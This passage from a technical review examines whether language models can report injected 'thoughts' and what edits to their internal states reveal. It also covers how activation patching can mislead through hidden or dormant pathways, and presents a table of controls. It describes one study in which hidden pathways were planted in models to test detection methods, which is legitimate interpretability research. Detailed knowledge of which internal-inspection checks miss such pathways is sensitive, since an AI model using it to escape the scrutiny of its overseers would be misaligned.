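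Lederman and Mahowald's controls also show that some of the reported detections were part of a broader tendency to make false claims. At one setting where detection was relatively strong, the injected model claimed to feel as though it had hands 29 per cent of the time. The rates of such false claims stayed below the rate for injected thoughts at the settings they considered most reliable. At many other layers, the model was as likely to report an injection in a different model as in itself.

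Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that Qwen-32B's answers still carried information about the injected concept after they had stopped steering. They asked the model to choose the concept from a numbered list of nine and measured the mutual information between the injected concept and the choice. This is 0 bits if the choice reveals nothing about the concept and log₂9, or 3.17 bits, if the choice is always right. It was 1.05 bits with the explanatory text and 1.66 bits with the best prompt. The model almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread".

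The researchers read these choices from an intermediate layer, not from the model's answers. They used a logit lens, which converts an intermediate vector into next-word probabilities as if it came from the last layer. Lederman and Mahowald object that the result shows only that the injected concept persists in the cache, not that the model recognises it as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. In their results, detection was no better than chance under the prompt that yielded the most information about the concept.

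Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether the reports concern activations at all. In some trials, they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought here too. This mistake is understandable if the only other option is to report no disturbance, since the prompt also changes what the model computes. But the models still failed to reliably distinguish the two cases when the researchers added text manipulation as a third option.

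A general sensitivity to anything unusual fits these results well but the prefill experiment less well. An unrelated concept should disturb the model about as much as "bread" does, yet Opus 4.1 was more willing to accept the planted word when the concept matched it. In that experiment, the content of the altered state affected the answer, even if the model could not have named it.

### A default answer of "no"

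*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how one model, Gemma3-27B, detects an injection. It breaks down the model's feed-forward layers into features, which are directions that tend to respond to recognisable patterns. In this account, the injection activates many features, called evidence carriers, in the next few layers. These suppress "gate" features in later layers that normally push the model to answer "no". Once the gate features are suppressed, the model can report an injection.

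Several interventions support this account. Returning the main gates to their normal values during an injection lowered detection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Copying the gates' suppressed values into runs without an injection made the model falsely report one up to 25.1 per cent of the time. Removing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate.

Macar and colleagues also tested whether some concept vectors just point towards "yes". If so, reversing such a vector should push the model towards "no". They took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions. In 23.3 per cent of pairs, both directions triggered detection, which a single "yes" direction can't explain.

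The model could tell injected runs from normal ones only after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, it reported injections about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. Post-training also seems to suppress some correct reports. When the researchers removed a direction linked to refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw what may be similar suppression in Qwen-32B, where the probability of "yes" approached 100 per cent around layer 60 and then dropped sharply in the final layers.

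But the Gemma circuit can't fully explain that result. Macar and colleagues' injections also reached the token just before the answer, so the feed-forward layers could respond to a disturbance in the current computation. With cache-only steering, the disturbance can reach the answer only through attention to the first turn. In Gemma, removing the output of whole attention layers barely affected detection, so the early part of the process must differ, even if similar gates operate later.

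### Reading the cache and knowing an intention

The text and the question stayed the same, so there is strong evidence that later answers can depend on an altered cache. That a model knows its own past intentions is a much stronger claim. Singh and colleagues set two conditions for strict introspection. The report must depend on internal states that an observer could not infer from the input, and the model must also represent something about those states, such as that its usual state has changed.

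A simple program could meet only the first condition. Suppose it prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector exceeds a certain length. Its reports could be accurate and depend on the internal state, but the program wouldn't represent that state as its own. The gates in Gemma might be a more elaborate version of this rule. Lindsey also requires a model to represent its own state before reporting it, but acknowledges that the experiments don't demonstrate this directly.

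Other evidence is also mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learned to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But when researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's judgements matched its own word probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

In the prefill experiment, a model that accepts "bread" as intended is mistaken, because the researcher chose the word. The injection can produce a false claim of intention, but this doesn't show that the model's ordinary claims are correct because it remembers what it was about to say.

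A better test would use an intention that the model formed itself. Before asking for a word, a researcher could give the model a hint that leads it towards "bread" in one run and "river" in another. Removing the hint's cache entries would leave the same visible text in both runs, but later entries might still carry the hint's effect. The researcher could let a copy of each run continue to check which word the model was about to say, then plant "bread" as the answer in both. If the model accepted "bread" only in the first run, and swapping the remaining cache entries reversed the results, its claim would depend on something much closer to an intention than an injected vector is.

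## When an edited memory is one the model would never form

An injected vector can put a model into a state that no conversation would produce, and the same objection applies to memory interventions in general. A changed input always leads to a reachable state, meaning one that some history produces. Overwriting part of a memory carries no such guarantee. (A reachable state can still be off-distribution if only strange inputs lead to it, such as a page of random characters.)

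### Two copies that always agree

Suppose a T-maze agent stores its cue twice, as m₁ and m₂. The cue "left" sets both to 1, and "right" sets both to −1. No walk through the maze leads to the state (1, −1). At the junction, the network computes its left-minus-right score by adding the outputs of two units:

score = 2·m₂ + 2·max(0, m₁ − m₂)

Because the copies always agree, the second unit outputs 0 in every ordinary run, and the agent turns according to m₂ alone.

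| Run | m₁ | m₂ | First unit | Second unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue "left" | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cue "right" | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Cue "right", m₁ copied from the left run | 1 | −1 | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| Cue "left", m₁ copied from the right run | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The patch in the third row has a normalised effect of exactly 1, but the whole effect comes from a unit that never fires in an ordinary run. A researcher would naturally mistake this for evidence that the agent reads its cue from m₁.

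The reverse patch, in the last row, changes nothing. This is a warning sign, but it is inconclusive because the formula is the same as 2·max(m₁, m₂). An agent that turns left whenever either copy encodes "left" would give identical scores, so these patches can't show whether m₁ is a spare copy of the cue or a trigger for a normally silent unit.

### How far common edits move a model

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that partial patches will take most models outside their natural states if a researcher tries enough pairs of states. In the simplest case, the natural states fill a disc of radius r. One state lies at (r, 0) from the centre and another at (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of the first state with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the centre. Patching is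 safe only if every value of one coordinate can occur with every value of the others, a condition that correlated variables break.

The researchers also measured the problem in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They tested three methods: adding the average difference between two conditions, using a form of DAS to exchange directions, and replacing a vector with its reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a few active features. They compared edited and natural vectors by the Earth Mover's Distance, the minimum average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. For all three methods, the edited vectors were farther from natural vectors than natural vectors were from each other.

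An edited memory h + v can be harmless even if the model would never form it. If the next weight matrix W maps the deviation v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, and the deviation has no effect on the later computation. An unusual state can also be acceptable when the goal is only to control the model's behaviour, although the same state would undermine a claim about how the model normally works.

The paper describes two harmful kinds. One is a hidden pathway, like the second unit in the two-copy agent. The other is a dormant change, where an edit has no visible effect in one context but alters the output in another. In the paper's small example, a context value between 0.75 and 1 leads to a third answer only after an edit. A sequential agent meets new contexts at every step, so an edit that looks harmless now could change an action much later.

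As a remedy, the researchers add a penalty while searching for the directions to exchange. They average natural states that have the variable values the edit is supposed to produce, and penalise the distance between this average, h_natural, and the edited state:

penalty = ½·|h_edited − h_natural|² − ½·cos(h_edited, h_natural)

In a language model, giving this penalty a small weight reduced the divergence without lowering the accuracy of the exchanges. In an artificial task with ten classes, a version of the penalty that covers only the relevant directions cut the Earth Mover's Distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. The directions it found also worked better on classes left out of the search.

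The penalty reduces divergence of every kind, so it makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out. It also requires natural examples of the intended combination, which don't exist for (1, −1) in the two-copy agent or for "two 1s, odd" in a network that counts 1s.

### A direction that works through a dormant pathway

A search for the most effective direction can find a hidden pathway in a layer that contributes almost nothing to the task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and explain it with a tiny network. Its input x produces three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and its output is

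y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

so the network simply returns x. The first hidden number varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could change the output but is dormant, because it is always 0. Only the third carries the value.

Suppose the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 5, and the researcher patches along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂. The recipient's state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the donor's value. The output changes because the difference in the disconnected number, h₁, has moved the dormant one, h₂, away from 0. Patching either number alone would have left the output at 1.

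Each feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues used a two-name version of the task that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso gave Mamba-370m. A typical sentence mentions Mary and John and stops just before naming the person John gives milk to, so the next word should be "Mary". The researchers searched for a direction that represents which name comes first, both in the feed-forward part of layer 8, which earlier work had found to matter little for this task, and in the residual stream just after it.

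The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At values above 100%, the model on average preferred the wrong name.

| What the researchers copied | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| The whole vector | −8 | 123.6 |

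In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. In the feed-forward layer, one direction had a large effect, while the whole vector containing it had a slight opposite effect. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

They argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to the problem, because everything computed at that token position must pass through it. A GRU's state has a similar advantage, since information from the past can reach the network only through that state. But the three hidden numbers in the tiny network are also its only route from input to output, so being the only route does not guarantee that a patch will avoid the problem.

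### Whether to call it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They point out that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a good representation can have a disconnected part. In the tiny network, h₃ is clearly the right answer, yet its direction, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching with only the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives 1.8 instead of 5.

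That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues' test rescales the remainder to length 1, which gives the correct value of 5. But the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling. So removing the disconnected part can't distinguish the right direction from the wrong one in this network, with or without rescaling.

Wu and colleagues also consider the effect in GPT-2 too weak to count as a discovery. The feed-forward patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, whereas their own search in the residual stream reached 70 per cent. They add that the preference measure can fall by about half when the probability of the right name only drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection, arguing that models often spread a signal over several components, so a component matters if patching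 it removes nearly half the preference, even if that patch alone rarely changes the answer.

The two groups also disagree about an experiment on facts. Makelov and colleagues made the larger GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by patching one direction, but they trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the donor's answer. They would train on many facts and test on new ones.

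Both groups agree that we can learn little about how GPT-2 handles name order from the layer-8 feed-forward activations. The last row of the table is the most persuasive evidence for this, because it doesn't depend on the disputed way of splitting a direction. If copying a whole layer from the donor doesn't transfer a variable, but copying a single direction within that layer seems to, then copying the direction has probably created the effect. The layer could instead contain two signals that normally cancel, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely in as many layers as their argument covers.

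### Planting a pathway to see which tests find it

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful patches worked for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026) addressed this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stay inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers don't change. After each patch, they could switch the pathways off and check whether the effect disappeared. The tasks were choosing a singular or plural verb and choosing "he" or "she".

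Two measures of how far an edited state lies from natural ones failed as safeguards on the pronoun task. They scored 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance, at picking out the successes that depended on planted pathways. These misleading patches tended to lie closer to natural states than the genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change to the state can trigger a pathway, while altering the model's own variable often takes a larger change.

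DAS was good at finding the planted pathways. For three of the four types of pathway, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on the planted pathway. On the verb task, the share ranged from 0.2 per cent in GPT-2 to 76 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, a penalty on unusual activity in later layers cut the share from nearly all to under 5 per cent, but also lowered the success rate somewhat.

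In a more reliable test, Liu and Chen restrict each feed-forward unit after the edit to the range it shows in natural runs with the same answer, then measure how much of the model's preference disappears. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 on the same three types of pathway. The fourth type spreads its effect over 128 units and keeps each within its normal range, so only their combination is unusual. On the three larger models, the test scored only 0.39 to 0.70 for this type, and more elaborate versions helped in some cases but not others.

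In unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard patches appeared to rely on out-of-range activity. This is encouraging for standard patching on these tasks, but the same check detected at most 2.6 per cent of the successes that used the fourth type of planted pathway, so natural pathways of that type could be common or rare.

### When another component makes up for the change

Hidden pathways can make part of a memory seem more important than it is. Redundant storage and compensation can have the opposite effect.

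The two-copy agent turns left even after a researcher overwrites one copy, because the other copy is enough to produce the turn. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in general, the effect of patching a component is a poor guide to the effect of removing it. With several copies, patching one may change the answer even though removing one does not. Redundancy can also make a single patch overshoot the donor's score, which is another possible explanation for group C in the first T-maze example.

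With compensation, another component changes its output in response to the edit. GPT-2, for example, has backup attention heads that help supply the right name when researchers disable the main ones. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds backups by removing the main circuit, then testing which previously weak components have become important. Researchers should be able to use the same approach on a memory by disabling the known copy of a cue and repeating the search.

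Apparent compensation may be only the loss of an opposing influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one component adds 5 to the score and another responds to it by subtracting 2. Removing the first also removes the second's response, so the score falls by 3 rather than 5, even though no backup has taken over. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this explains some cases of apparent self-repair. Backup and the loss of suppression can also occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that when researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time, the backup response grew while the suppression of copied text almost disappeared.

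Agents can also recover from an edit over time, as the navigation agents did, so its effect may disappear before a researcher looks for it.

Redundancy can also make a component's effect depend on the values of other components. In the two-copy agent, changing m₁ from −1 to 1 adds 4 to the score if m₂ is −1 and nothing if m₂ is 1. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that patching estimates include such interactions. The interactions grow with the distance between the original and patched activations, and they are negligible where the model is nearly linear between the two. It is therefore better to choose donors that differ from the recipient only as much as needed to answer the question.

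### What each safeguard rules out

No single control deals with all these problems.

| Safeguard | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Whole memory from a legitimate history | A memory that no history could produce | A mismatch between the memory and the present input |
| Self-swap | Effects of the copying procedure or random noise | Disruption by any foreign memory |
| Random direction of equal size | Effects of any disturbance that large | A hidden pathway along the chosen direction |
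| Donor with an irrelevant history | Effects of any foreign memory | Another variable that changes along with the relevant one |
| Patching in both directions | Treating a one-way effect as both sufficient and necessary | A hidden pathway that works both ways |
| Agreement between two methods | An error specific to one method | An error common to both |

A mismatch is still possible in the first row because a legitimate memory and a legitimate observation may never occur together. Zhang and colleagues constructed robot tests in which two real histories led to the same scene, so each memory fitted that scene. When they replaced memories in the middle of ordinary episodes, the new memory was not guaranteed to fit. They measured the mismatch at the point of replacement and attributed the results to the replacement as a whole.

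The self-swaps reproduced the robot's actions and the block's path exactly, which shows that the copying procedure worked. But a self-swap restores the model's own state, so it can't test for problems that only a different memory would cause.

Random directions are a weak control if the policy doesn't read most of the random change. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes a stricter control for a vision model that combines Mamba with attention. The control keeps the size and position of the original change but removes its relation to what the block had computed. One variant flips signs, so every channel still changes by the same amount. With these controls, the study found that the model's compensation depended on the content of the removed blocks, not the size of the disturbance.

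Finding no significant difference between irrelevant histories doesn't show that they have the same effect, because a small experiment may be too imprecise to detect a difference. Zhang and colleagues used a stricter test for their two detours, which required the whole 90 per cent interval for the difference in correct choices to lie within 10 percentage points of zero, and it did.

Agreement is most informative when the methods have different weaknesses. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) used steering, patching, noise, swaps and blocked attention to study how Gemma 3 states its confidence in an answer. Blocking attention complements the other four methods because it leaves the stored vectors unchanged. The study's edits moved activations about equally far from normal at two neighbouring token positions but affected the stated confidence very differently. General disruption can't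 easily explain that difference, but a hidden pathway at the first position still could, since Liu and Chen found that distance from normal is a poor guide to whether a patch used such a pathway.

A pathway made from an unusual combination of ordinary values could pass every test in the table. A dormant change could also pass them all if the researcher never tries the context that reveals it.

The hardest case is when two variables agree in every natural run. Copying a whole memory keeps the state reachable but changes both variables, while copying only one variable creates a combination the model never forms. A new input can sometimes separate them. In the customer-service tests, changing the rule changed the right decision while the customer's role stayed fixed. If no input can separate the variables, the researcher has to create an unreachable state and check whether the later computation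 stays within its normal range, as Liu and Chen's fourth type of pathway does.
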